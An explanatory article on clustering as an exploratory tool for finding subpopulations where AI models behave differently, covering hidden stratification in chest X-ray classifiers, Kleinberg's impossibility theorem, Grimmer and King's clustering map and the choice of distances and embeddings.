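# Using clustering to generate hypotheses about subpopulations in unlabelled data

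## Why analysts cluster data before they have a hypothesis

Clustering sorts cases into groups by similarity, without a predefined list of groups. Cases can be patients, photographs, conversations with a chatbot, or anything else an analyst has many of. *Data clustering* (Jain, 2009) gives a working definition of the task, which is to find K groups among n objects, given a representation of the objects and a measure of similarity, so that similarity is high within each group and low between groups. Each resulting group is a *cluster*. *Clustering* means both the activity and the resulting division of the data.

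A *subpopulation* is a kind of case that exists in the world from which the data come, whether or not any cluster matches it. Some clusters match subpopulations well. Jain describes a handwriting recogniser whose developers clustered samples of the same letter and found three ways of writing "f" and three of writing "y". Writers really did form the letters in these ways, and recognition improved once each way had its own model. In other cases the match is doubtful. Hallquist (2026), in *Cluster Analysis as an Exploratory Data Analysis Tool*, divided 2,800 people into four groups by their personality scores, using k-means, a common algorithm that assigns each case to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. The groups contained 535, 661, 757 and 847 people, and Hallquist warned students not to read them as four personality types. K-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests. There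 is also no single correct clustering to compare the result with, since the quality of a clustering depends on what the user wants it for, as von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argued in *Clustering*.

People who study AI models mostly use clustering to learn on what kinds of cases a model behaves differently. They hope to end up with a *behavioural hypothesis*, a statement in words such as "this model misses collapsed lungs more often when the patient has no chest drain". A cluster alone isn't a hypothesis, because you can't use a list of 400 case numbers to predict anything about the next case until somebody works out what the 400 have in common.

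### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

Clustering comes before a hypothesis because it is a form of exploratory analysis. In *Styles of data analysis, and their implications for statistical computing*, the statistician John Tukey (1980) described exploratory analysis as detective work, a search for clues to what might be going on. He thought good exploratory tools turn up many clues, and he expected some of them to prove misleading when more data arrive.

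Tukey's definition of confirmatory analysis requires more than a significance test. He classed standard errors, confidence statements and tests as critical analysis, which assesses how uncertain an indication is, and kept the word "confirmatory" for critical analysis of "an unexplored body of data". Typically, an analyst explores one dataset, settles on a question and a calculation, and then carries out that calculation on a parallel dataset that nobody has explored. By this definition, a p-value from the same data that suggested the hypothesis is not confirmatory, however small it is. Tukey admitted that analysts can't always separate exploration from confirmation cleanly, since nobody can analyse the economics of the twentieth century in ignorance of the depression of 1929.

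Not every statistician accepts Tukey's division between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing* (2025), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, argues that graphs and p-values belong together because both are ways of checking a model. That seems right about the methods, since a plot and a test can address the same question. But it doesn't settle which data to use for exploring and which for confirming, the part of Tukey's distinction that matters when a cluster has suggested the hypothesis.

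Clustering is an exploratory method. Hallquist advises students to treat a clustering as "a map, not a verdict". Jain lists generating hypotheses and detecting anomalies among the main uses of clustering, alongside classifying organisms and compressing data.

Clustering comes early in the work largely because it requires little prior knowledge. Jain, Murty and Flynn (1999) recommended it for problems where the analyst has little prior information and must make as few assumptions as possible. The alternative is to divide the data into *slices*, subsets that share a describable property, such as women over 70 or images from one make of scanner. Slicing is simpler and its results need no interpretation, but it requires that somebody has recorded the property. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes slicing by recorded attributes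 as the standard approach in medical applications, but one that cannot detect failures caused by anything missing from the clinical logs. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the records a developer has.

Clustering also reduces how much a person has to read. Tukey trusted the eye more than any technique. In a line from February 1980, reproduced in the blog post *Tukey quote I half-remembered*, he called it "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". But finding clusters by eye requires data that can be plotted. Jain remarks that people are excellent at spotting clusters in two dimensions and perhaps three, but need an algorithm beyond that. Texts and images are usually given to the algorithm as *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers, often hundreds long, arranged so that similar cases lie close together.

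Anthropic's system Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is a large-scale example, built for a chatbot that handles millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as its topic, and Clio turns the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster from a sample of its conversations, and Clio arranges the thousands of clusters into a hierarchy with a few dozen broad headings at the top. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To test the method, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio placed them under the right headings 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the method recovers planted topics, but weaker evidence about how it performs on real conversations,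 whose topics aren't known in advance.

The most distinctive reason to cluster is that it can reveal groups nobody thought to ask about, whereas a benchmark covers only the problems its designers had in mind. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio to look for "unknown unknowns", and one of its uses was to detect coordinated misuse. With it they found and banned a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to produce spam for search engines. A single request for a keyword-heavy article looks harmless, and the pattern is visible only across many such requests.

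### Two senses of "unlabelled"

*Unlabelled data* here means data with no column stating which group each case belongs to. Such data may still contain correct answers. For example, a hospital archive may hold the correct diagnosis for every X-ray but no group label showing which patients had a chest drain. A log of chatbot conversations normally has neither group labels nor correct answers.

An analyst who has correct answers would naturally compare a model's accuracy across clusters. Without them, the analyst can still measure other behaviour, such as how often the model refuses a request, how confident it is, and how long its outputs are. Clio's interface, for example, lets an analyst colour the clusters by the fraction of refusals. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) also compares what the models wrote. Its method clusters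 the prompts, samples 20 responses per model in each cluster by default, and has another language model describe, without an answer key, how the responses differ in meaning.

Comparisons of this kind show a difference but not whether it is a fault. Suppose a model refuses 2% of requests overall and 30% of those in a cluster about medicine doses for pets. The model may be overcautious there, or it may be right to refuse so many if they are dangerous. To find out, somebody has to read a sample of the requests and judge, or obtain correct answers for the sample.

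### How an average hides a group

Even an analyst who has every correct answer can miss a badly served group, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model is right on 96% of the cases that make up 95% of the data, and right on only 56% of the remaining 5%. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.56 = 0.912 + 0.028 = 0.94.

An overall accuracy of 94% doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in one group, because a model that was right on 94% of every kind of case would get the same score. In 10,000 cases, the large group has 9,500 members and 380 errors, while the small group has 500 members and 220 errors. The small group therefore makes up 5% of the cases but accounts for about 37% of the errors, and its members are eleven times as likely to get a wrong answer.

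A group that makes up a share p of the data and scores g points below the rest lowers the overall score by p × g. Here that is 0.05 × 40 points, or 2 points. The smaller the group, the larger the gap can be without lowering the average much. The average can even rise while the group's results get worse. If a new version of the model moves from 96% to 97% on the large group and falls from 56% to 40% on the small one, overall accuracy rises slightly, to 94.15%. Measuring overall accuracy more precisely would not reveal these problems. The analyst has to split the data, which requires some idea of where to split it.

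### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave this problem its name in medical imaging. *Hidden stratification* means that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect a model's training, its performance and patient outcomes. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different kinds of tumour, and a score for the whole label mostly reflects the common kinds.

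Their best-known example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They took an existing image classifier, a DenseNet-121 neural network that another researcher had trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the images the model had got wrong and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains so that the team could score the model on each group.

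The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). An AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen image with the disease above a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Collapsed-lung cases in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Drains appeared in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases, so the test results mostly reflected the easier group. The model had probably learned, in part, to detect the treatment. It did worse on untreated patients, who are the ones a detector would help, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill and a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and is usually out of danger.

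A person found this group without clustering, by reading through the model's errors, which took a specialist's time and a set of correct diagnoses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then ran k-means on the model's internal representation of the images to see whether it would have pointed to the same group. It would have, since drains appeared in 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster they selected and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On a second collection, of bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure barely separated the subgroups they already knew about. Later methods, such as the one proposed in *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), use the model's errors to form the clusters.

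Any division of a test set could produce some gaps in accuracy by chance. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) checked this on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. They trained a model on the broad classes only. In some classes, accuracy on the worst subclass was more than 30 points below accuracy on the class as a whole. Shuffling the subclass labels at random reduced the variance between subclasses by 66% on average, so most of the variation reflected real differences between the subclasses. Removing three quarters of the dolphin photographs from training lowered accuracy by 4 points on marine mammals as a whole and by 14 points on dolphins.

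Some newer systems still have the drain problem. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight large pretrained image models on a set in which about 74% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a chest drain, compared with 11% of the other images. For the smallest collapses, the best model caught 96.7% of cases when a drain was present. When there was no drain, none of the eight did better than guessing until the researchers fully retrained them, and the best then caught only 72%.

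Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues examined a commercial model in 2021 that had an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and performed well in every subgroup they tested, including images with and without a chest drain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found only a small gap for MedCLIP, which scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. That result calls for some caution because part of their drain labelling was automatic, and three of the five images they inspected by eye showed a drain that the label had missed. Given these results, it isn't safe to assume that chest X-ray classifiers in general do worse without a drain, so this remains a hypothesis to test on each model.

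### The order of the work

An analyst who starts from unlabelled data first decides what should make two cases similar, then forms groups and checks whether the algorithm would have produced similar groups from data with no real groups. The analyst then examines the *outliers*, the cases that lie far from the others or fit their cluster badly. After that, the analyst reads samples from the groups, compares the model's behaviour across them, and states any difference as a hypothesis. Finally, the analyst tests that hypothesis on data not used to form it.

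## Why no clustering is the correct one

A supervised model learns from examples with correct answers. A *loss function*, a formula that turns the model's errors into a single number, defines its goal. To compare two models that detect collapsed lungs, an analyst can compute the loss of each on new X-rays and keep the model with the lower loss. An analyst exploring unlabelled data has no such formula, because the aim is to notice something useful that nobody has described yet.

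Hennig (2015) points out in *What are the true clusters?* that most clustering methods implicitly define the true clusters through their own formulas. K-means, for example, looks for the centres that minimise the sum of squared distances between each case and its nearest centre. This is close to what an analyst needs when replacing thousands of images with a few typical ones. But if the analyst wants to know which requests make a chatbot behave oddly, a low sum of squares is at best a hint that the clusters will help.

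Clustering is therefore a *heuristic*, a procedure that often finds something useful but isn't guaranteed to. Computer scientists also use the word for the narrower reason that almost all natural clustering formulas are NP-hard to optimise, according to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020). This means that nobody knows an algorithm that finds the best score quickly on every dataset. Simple algorithms still regularly return the groups that people find intuitive. Daniely, Linial and Saks (2012) argued in *Clustering is difficult only when it does not matter* that an algorithm can often find a good clustering efficiently if one exists. Ben-David (2015) reviewed this line of work in *Computational Feasibility of Clustering under Clusterability Assumptions* and thought the claim might be partly right, but found it far from formally substantiated. The dispute matters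 less for exploration than it may seem, because the analyst would still have to decide whether a formula fits the purpose even if an algorithm could always find its best score.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

*An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) proposes three conditions that every sensible clustering method might be expected to meet, even without a formula for the goal. They apply to any function that takes the distances between all pairs of points and divides the points into clusters.

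- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged. Switching from metres to feet should make no difference.
- *Richness*: for every possible division of the points, there are some distances that make the function return it.
- *Consistency*: if points in the same cluster move closer together or stay put, and points in different clusters move further apart or stay put, the function returns the same clusters as before.

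Kleinberg proved that no function meets all three conditions. Columbia University's *Theory of Clustering* gives a short proof that shows the conflict with only three points, A, B and C. Suppose some function meets all the conditions. By richness, there is one set of distances for which it keeps the points separate, and another for which it groups A with B and leaves C alone. Suppose the first two rows here give those distances.

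| | A to B | A to C | B to C | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | A, B and C separate |
| Row 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | A with B, C alone |
| Row 3 (row 2 times five) | 5 | 15 | 15 | ? |

Scale invariance requires the method to give row 3 the same clusters as row 2, so A goes with B. But every distance in row 3 is longer than in row 1, where each point is its own cluster and all distances therefore run between clusters. Consistency then requires the method to keep A, B and C separate, so it can't satisfy both conditions. The same conflict arises with other numbers, because multiplying row 2 by a large enough number always makes every distance at least as long as in row 1.

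*On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) observes that scale invariance and richness conflict even with only two points. Two points have a single distance between them, and changing it amounts to changing the units, so a scale-invariant method must give the same clustering whatever the distance is, but richness requires that some distance group the points together and another separate them.

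With three or more points, a method can meet any two of the conditions. Kleinberg's examples all use *single linkage*, which starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. The examples differ only in when the joining stops.

| Stop joining when | Condition lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| K clusters remain | Richness | The method never returns any other number of clusters |
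| The next gap is longer than a fixed distance | Scale invariance | A change of units changes which gaps are too long |
| The next gap is longer than a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data | Consistency | Stretching the largest distance raises the limit for every other gap |

The loss of consistency is the least obvious of these. If three points each lie 1 unit from the others and the fraction is one half, the limit is 0.5 and the points stay separate. If one pair is then moved to 2 units apart, the limit rises to 1 and the method joins all three points, although the only change was to push two separate points further apart. *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, a set of online notes, gives a general version of this example.

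K-means violates both richness and consistency. It violates richness because the analyst fixes the number of clusters, and Kleinberg proved that it violates consistency. His example has a large loose group and a small tight one, which k-means separates when K is 2. If the large group contracts into two tight halves, k-means gets a better score by placing a centre in each half, so the small group no longer has its own cluster.

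Kleinberg thought the theorem helped to explain why researchers had never unified the field of clustering, and he suggested classifying methods by the trade-off each one makes. He also showed that some methods can meet all three conditions if one is weakened, so that the permitted changes in distance may either split the old clusters or merge them, instead of leaving them exactly as they were.

### Scoring clusterings instead of producing them

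In *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), Ackerman and Ben-David traced the contradiction to Kleinberg's consistency condition. They agreed that tightening a set of clusters and moving them apart should never make those clusters less convincing. But Kleinberg's condition also forbids any other clustering from becoming the best one. In their counterexample, six clear clusters move apart unevenly until they form three obvious groups. The division into three is now better, even though the division into six is no worse than before.

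Ackerman and Ben-David's remedy was to apply the conditions to a *clustering-quality measure*, a function that takes a dataset and a clustering of it and returns a score. Consistency then means that tightening the clusters and moving them apart never worsens that clustering's score, though the scores of other clusterings may improve more. Richness means that every non-trivial clustering gets the best score for some set of distances. Ackerman and Ben-David also added a fourth condition, that the score must not depend on the identities of individual points, and proved that a measure can satisfy all four.

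They proved it with an example, the *relative margin*. Each point's ratio is its distance to the nearest centre divided by its distance to the second nearest, so a point 2 units from its own centre and 8 units from the next scores 0.25. Each cluster's centre is one of its members, and the relative margin is the lowest average ratio that any choice of centres gives. A lower value means a better clustering. Doubling every distance doesn't change the ratios, and tightening and separating the clusters can only reduce the average. Researchers still check new measures against these conditions, as *Neighborhood Stability as a Measure of Nearest Neighbor Searchability* (2026) does for its own.

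The reply convincingly rebuts the view that Kleinberg's theorem means clustering makes no sense. But it doesn't supply a correct clustering, because many measures meet the four conditions and an analyst still has to choose between them. Different measures suit different kinds of cluster. The relative margin suits compact groups around a centre. Another of Ackerman and Ben-David's measures, the *weakest link*, depends on the longest hop needed to get from one member of a cluster to another through other members, and it suits groups that form long chains.

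Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, studied methods that return a hierarchy, with small clusters inside larger ones. When a cluster tightens into two halves, a hierarchy can keep the whole and add the halves. They proved that infinitely many of these methods satisfy versions of Kleinberg's three conditions together, and that no single one finds everything the others find. They also proved that all the methods satisfying the conditions return any cluster that is sufficiently well separated from the rest of the data. This gives some reassurance to an analyst whose groups lie far apart, but less to one whose groups merge gradually. The proof does not cover average linkage or Ward's method, two common ways of building a hierarchy, because both fail the conditions.

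### Natural groups and useful groups

Many people come to clustering believing that data contain natural groups and that a good algorithm will find them. Van Mechelen, Hennig and Kiers (2023), in *Onset of an outline map to get a hold on the jungle*, illustrate this belief with Plato's advice to divide things "where the natural joints are". Biological species and chemical elements are the usual candidates for such groups. The belief has some basis, because groups can exist before anyone clusters the data, as when people write the letter "f" in three different ways.

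*ClusBench* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to call one clustering method more useful than another as a general tool if it typically comes closer to known groups where these exist. It provides test data drawn from more than 200 public datasets whose groups have already been recorded. The paper accepts that an analyst with a new dataset has no such record to check against, and that scores computed from the data alone favour whichever method has a similar formula.

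That seems a fair way to choose a default method, but it is weak evidence that a particular clustering of new data is right. Hennig mainly objects that the recorded groups may not be the only real ones, and may not form clusters at all. Men and women are meaningful groups, for example, but their answers to an attitude survey may not differ. The same people may also divide into real groups in several ways, depending on the survey's questions.

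Even an analyst who knew exactly how the data arose would have to decide which groups to call the true clusters. Hennig gives an example of a distribution with five bell-shaped components. It has only four peaks, because two of the components share a centre, and with a suitable cut-off it has three regions of high density. K-means with five centres divides the data differently again, in a way that looks odd but best represents each point by the centre of its cluster.

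Hennig therefore asks what the analyst is trying to do. An analyst with a *realist* aim wants clusters that correspond to a meaningful difference in the world, while one with a *constructive* aim wants to split the data for a practical purpose, whether or not the groups differ in any deep way. For example, a shop that sends out five versions of a catalogue needs five groups of customers even if its customers vary smoothly. The two aims are not sharply separate. Marx took social classes to be a real feature of society and defined them by who owns the means of production. Other researchers define them by occupation, education, wealth or social contact, and some regard them only as a convenient way to describe inequality.

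Hennig lists 13 properties that an analyst might want from clusters, and several of them conflict. Small distances within each cluster are desirable if one image has to represent the others in its cluster in a database search. They are the wrong requirement for finding species, since a species may be spread over a wide area and vary a lot in size. Dense, connected regions may suit species better, but these can contain points that are very far apart. Clusterings also tend to be more stable with few clusters, which may leave each cluster too mixed to be useful.

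Hennig doesn't think this makes the choice of clustering arbitrary. He wants researchers to state what sort of clusters they are after and why, and to revise their aims in light of the data. In his advisory work, he often met people who worked out what they wanted only after seeing an unsuitable clustering, such as one with many groups too small to use. He thinks it is reasonable to change the method at that point, but that the result will normally need to be confirmed on new data.

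von Luxburg and colleagues put even more weight on purpose. Because they judge a clustering by its use, they call the search for an optimal all-purpose algorithm an attempt at the impossible, and propose sorting clustering problems by their use so that each type can have its own tests.

Judging a clustering by its use is easy when the use is definite. A clustering that compresses images is good if the compressed images look right. A clustering used for exploration is harder to judge, because it is meant to suggest hypotheses and the analyst learns only later whether they are any good. Von Luxburg and colleagues argue that exploration still needs strict statistical checks, even though a meaningless grouping might give somebody an idea, because people have limited time and noise won't lead them to a good hypothesis.

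A check that removes arbitrary clusters is worth having even if it can't show that the remaining clusters are the right ones. Suppose an analyst takes half an hour to read a sample from each of 40 clusters, and 30 of the clusters are arbitrary cuts through featureless data. The analyst then spends 15 of the 20 hours on groups that have nothing to explain, and may well think of an explanation for some of them anyway. Removing most of the 30 beforehand would save most of those 15 hours. *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (2026) describes such checks as surrogate criteria, used in place of a correct answer that nobody has.

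### A map of many clusterings

If no formula can pick the most useful clustering in advance, a person could look at many clusterings and choose one. The political scientists Grimmer and King (2011) built a method on this idea in *General Purpose Computer-Assisted Clustering and Conceptualization*. A person can't look at every clustering, because even the 13 documents in their smallest example, the White House biographies of US presidents from Roosevelt to Obama, can be divided into groups in 27,644,437 ways. But most of these divisions differ from some other division by only a document or two, so a person needs to see only a few that differ in important ways.

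Their software first counts the word stems in each document, leaving out very rare and very common ones. It then runs every published clustering method they could find that someone other than its developer had applied to text, plus others that had not been used on text before. This takes about 15 minutes on a moderately sized collection. The software then computes a distance between every two clusterings, based on the pairs of documents that one puts together and the other separates. It uses these distances to draw a flat map on which similar clusterings lie close together.

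The software can also form a new clustering at any point on the map between the methods. It does this by combining the nearby clusterings' groupings of the documents, giving more weight to closer clusterings. As the user moves a cursor across the map, one clustering gradually turns into another. Grimmer and King usually look first at four to six points that lie far apart, then search around the most promising one. They report that people usually settle on a clustering in 15 to 30 minutes.

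One point on the map of presidents puts Reagan and the two Bushes in one group and everybody else in another. A different point divides the presidents by period, separating Roosevelt to Carter from Reagan to Obama. Both divisions make sense, and each suggests different questions about the biographies. Grimmer and King also advise against favouring areas of the map where many established methods fall, since agreement among methods doesn't make a clustering more useful to a particular researcher.

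They compared clusterings chosen from such maps with categories that people had made by hand. Raters saw two documents at a time, without knowing where the pair came from, and rated them as unrelated (1), loosely related (2) or closely related (3). A clustering's score was the average rating for pairs from the same cluster minus the average for pairs from different clusters. Each comparison used 25 pairs and many raters.

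| Collection | Hand-made categories |
|---|---|
| 200 press releases from Senator Frank Lautenberg's office | 24, by the senator and his staff |
| 213 statements in George W. Bush's 2002 State of the Union address | 19, by the Policy Agendas Project, a research group |
| 250 Reuters financial news stories | 22, by Reuters with a consulting firm |

The clustering from the map scored higher on all three collections, and each time the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay above zero. Grimmer and King had picked the clusterings, but they took no part in the rating and kept the number of clusters close to the number of hand-made categories. The result shows that a person with the map can find groups that strangers recognise as coherent, though this doesn't mean the hand-made categories were bad, because their makers weren't trying to maximise this score. In the Bush speech, the largest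 cluster consisted of statements about the attacks of September 11, 2001. The researchers' scheme had put many of them under "other" because they contained no immediate policy.

An expert may still learn nothing from coherent groups, so Grimmer and King ran a second experiment with two scholars studying large collections of text. One was working on immigration in 2006 and the other on media coverage of genetic testing, and both had spent months reading their documents. Grimmer and King spent about an hour with each collection and chose two clusterings from the map. They added two from k-means and two from a more recent method. Each scholar studied a summary of all six for about half an hour, then judged which clustering was more informative in each of the 15 pairs.

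In both cases, one of the two clusterings from the map beat all five others. The second one from the map came fourth out of six for immigration and tied with the two k-means clusterings for genetic testing.

This was a very small experiment. If the scholars had ranked the six clusterings at random, one of Grimmer and King's would have come top in both cases one time in nine. The comparison also favoured the map because people had selected its clusterings by looking at them, while the others came straight from an algorithm. That selection is central to the method, but it means the experiment can't separate the value of the map from the value of an hour of human attention. The scholars judged how informative the clusterings were, so the experiment didn't test whether people form true hypotheses from clusters.

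### Partisan taunting

Grimmer and King's best evidence comes from following one cluster through to a test. In an influential 1974 book, the political scientist David Mayhew argued that members of Congress who want re-election engage in three basic activities: claiming credit, advertising themselves and taking positions. The Lautenberg press releases contained clear clusters for all three. Grimmer and King also found a cluster that didn't fit Mayhew's scheme. Its releases mocked or insulted the other party, and they named the category *partisan taunting*. One release was headlined "Senator Lautenberg Blasts Republicans as 'Chicken Hawks'". The senator's staff had filed these releases under various headings, including civil rights, healthcare and government oversight. The cluster appeared throughout a region of the map, so a user could have found it without landing on one exact point.

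At this stage the category described 200 documents from one politician, who might have been unusually rude. To check whether other senators also taunted their opponents, Grimmer and King collected all 64,033 press releases that senators issued from 2005 to 2007. Three assistants sorted a random 500 of them into categories, with about 83% agreement, and the researchers settled the disagreements by reading the releases. They then applied a statistical method to these 500 to estimate the share of taunts for each senator in each year, which gave 301 estimates. Overall, 27% of the releases were partisan taunts. Lautenberg can account for at most three of the 301 estimates, so other senators taunted too.

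The new category also led Grimmer and King to a hypothesis about which senators taunt. A senator whose voters mostly belong to one party can insult the other at little political risk, while a senator in a closely divided state risks offending voters they need. Taunting should therefore be rarer in competitive states. To test this, they used George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote to measure how Republican each state was. Where Bush's share was higher, Republican senators taunted more and Democratic senators taunted less, as the hypothesis predicted.

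The 27% is stronger evidence than the pattern across states, because it comes from people reading a random sample of documents that played almost no part in suggesting the category. Grimmer and King show the pattern across states in a scatter plot with smoothed trend lines. Most senators appear in it up to three times, so it contains fewer than 301 independent cases despite having 301 points. Safe states may also differ from competitive ones in other ways that affect how senators write. Still, the plot bears out a prediction that could have failed.

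Grimmer and King remark that it makes no sense to ask whether their categorisation is "true". Another researcher could divide the same 200 press releases differently without making a mistake. But claims about how many senators taunt, and where, are true or false. Clustering Lautenberg's releases raised a question worth asking, but answering it required the other senators' press releases.

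## Choosing what makes two cases similar

Grimmer and King's software represented each press release by its word stems. If it had recorded only the date and length of each release, no clustering method could have grouped the taunts together, because nothing in the data would have distinguished them from other releases. Hennig (2015) argues in *Clustering strategy and method selection* that the variables define what the clusters mean. He also thinks that preparing the data sometimes matters more than the choice of clustering method.

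This is a reason to be careful with software that picks variables automatically. Suppose a researcher wants groups that reflect people's economic position, but the software drops income because it varies smoothly and closely tracks savings. The remaining variables may produce neater clusters, but those clusters no longer describe what the researcher set out to study. Hennig accepts automatic selection when the aim is mainly exploratory or when some variables are probably noise.

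### Distance and scale

Once each case is a list of p numbers, the analyst needs a formula for how far apart two lists are. The usual default is *Euclidean distance*, the straight-line distance between two points:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₚ − yₚ)²]

This formula treats one unit of any variable as equal to one unit of any other. For example, suppose person A is 25 and earns 50,000 a year, B is 65 and earns 50,500, and C is 26 and earns 52,000. Most people would say that A resembles C, but when the formula is applied to the raw ages and incomes, A is about four times closer to B.

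| | Raw distance | Distance after standardising |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | √(40² + 500²) ≈ 502 | √(2.67² + 0.025²) ≈ 2.67 |
| A to C | √(1² + 2,000²) ≈ 2,000 | √(0.067² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.12 |

The last column divides each difference by the variable's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread, which is 15 years for age and 20,000 for income. A gap of 40 years is now large and a gap of 500 in income is tiny, so C becomes A's nearest neighbour. Any algorithm that works from these distances would group the three people differently after this scaling, although the data are the same.

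Even when variables share the same units, those that vary more can have more influence on which cases count as similar. Hallquist standardised five personality scores for this reason, although they all ran from roughly 1 to 6.

Standardising isn't always right, though. Hennig gives the example of a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 10, in which almost everybody answers some of the questions between 4 and 7. If this means that people had no strong views on those questions, it makes sense for the questions to count for less, but standardising would make them count as much as the rest. The method of standardising matters too. Rescaling every variable to run from 0 to 1 lets a single extreme value squeeze a variable's other values together, so that the variable hardly affects the clusters.

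Sometimes the analyst also has to change the spacing between a variable's values. For a study of social class, Hennig wanted the step from an income of 20,000 to 40,000 to count about as much as the step from 2 million to 4 million, so he took the logarithm of income. He did the same with savings, but some people have no savings and zero has no logarithm, so he first added a constant c to everybody's savings. With c = 1, the gap between savings of 0 and 100 is about as wide as the gap between 100 and 10,000, and many algorithms would put people without savings in a cluster of their own. Hennig chose c = 50, which makes the first gap only about a quarter as wide as the second, because having no savings is not very different socially from having a few hundred dollars.

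Other distances express other ideas of similarity. *Manhattan distance* adds up the absolute differences without squaring them. Two cases that differ by 4 on one variable are as far apart as two that differ by 1 on each of four variables, whereas Euclidean distance puts the first pair twice as far apart. *Cosine distance* compares only the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size:

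cosine distance = 1 − (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₚyₚ) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, its Euclidean distance from zero. If the numbers are word counts, a document and the same document pasted twice have a cosine distance of 0, because every count doubles and the direction stays the same, but their Euclidean distance could be large. Cosine distance is therefore common for text. Many embedding models rescale their output so that every embedding has length 1. The squared Euclidean distance is then twice the cosine distance, so the two measures rank a case's neighbours in the same order, and choosing between them matters much less than choosing the embedding.

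### What general embeddings treat as similar

With embeddings, a neural network produces the variables instead of the analyst choosing them, and the network's training determines which cases end up close together. Text embedding models typically start as models that have learned to fill in missing words. Developers then train them on hundreds of millions of pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer, to place related texts near each other and unrelated ones far apart. They often train image embedding models the same way, using pictures and their captions. Related texts are usually about the same thing, so the resulting embeddings mostly reflect subject matter.

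In *Controllable Clustering with LLM-driven Embeddings*, Pang-Naylor, Manivasagan and colleagues (2025) measured how strong this tendency is. They used three collections in which every text had two unrelated labels, such as the topic of a customer's message and whether its tone was positive or rude. They clustered the embeddings with k-means and compared the clusters with each label using the *V-measure*, which is 1 if the clusters match the labels exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. For 1,000 customer messages, the clusters scored 0.81 on topic and 0.00 on tone. These clusters would not have helped an analyst check whether a model treats rude customers differently, because they did not separate rude messages from positive ones.

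More recent models have not removed the problem. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tested 25 ways of representing text, including four embedding models released in 2025, on 62,899 documents. Language models wrote the documents to specifications that varied subject, form, formality and region separately. The scores are adjusted Rand indices, which measure how closely two groupings agree, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

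| Property of the document | Best score among the 25 |
|---|---|
| Subject | 0.52 |
| Form, such as sermon or map | 0.09 |
| Register, such as casual or technical | 0.07 |
| Region | 0.01 |

Embeddings can contain information about register despite the low score. When Bommarito trained a simple classifier on labelled examples, it told the eight registers apart fairly well from one model's embeddings, scoring 0.60 where random guessing would score about 0.12. But that information contributes little to the distances between documents, much as age contributed little next to income before standardising. Bommarito gave all the models plain text without instructions, which may understate what some of them can do, and tested no model with more than about 600 million parameters.

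The same pattern appears with images. In *CIM-Embed*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) clustered 5,373 products using their pictures and descriptions. An existing general model recovered the 50 product categories with a V-measure of 0.89. On 449 tasks that required grouping by attributes such as colour or material, the same model scored 0.51 and the best general model scored 0.53. The best model's adjusted Rand index was only 0.24, so its groups matched the intended ones less closely than the V-measure suggests.

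General embeddings also capture differences that the analyst may want to ignore. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who clusters senators' tweets together with summaries of bills to find political topics. Many of the clusters contain mostly tweets or mostly bills, because the difference in style between tweets and bills is larger than the difference between topics.

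### Steering the embedding

An analyst who knows which difference is getting in the way can remove it. Fan and colleagues did this with linear concept erasure, which needs a label for the unwanted variable, such as the source of each document. The method makes the smallest linear change to the embeddings that leaves them uncorrelated with the label. In the simplest case, with two sources such as tweets and bills whose embeddings are equally spread out in every direction, it removes the direction from the average tweet to the average bill. Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict a document's source from its embedding better than always guessing the more common source would.

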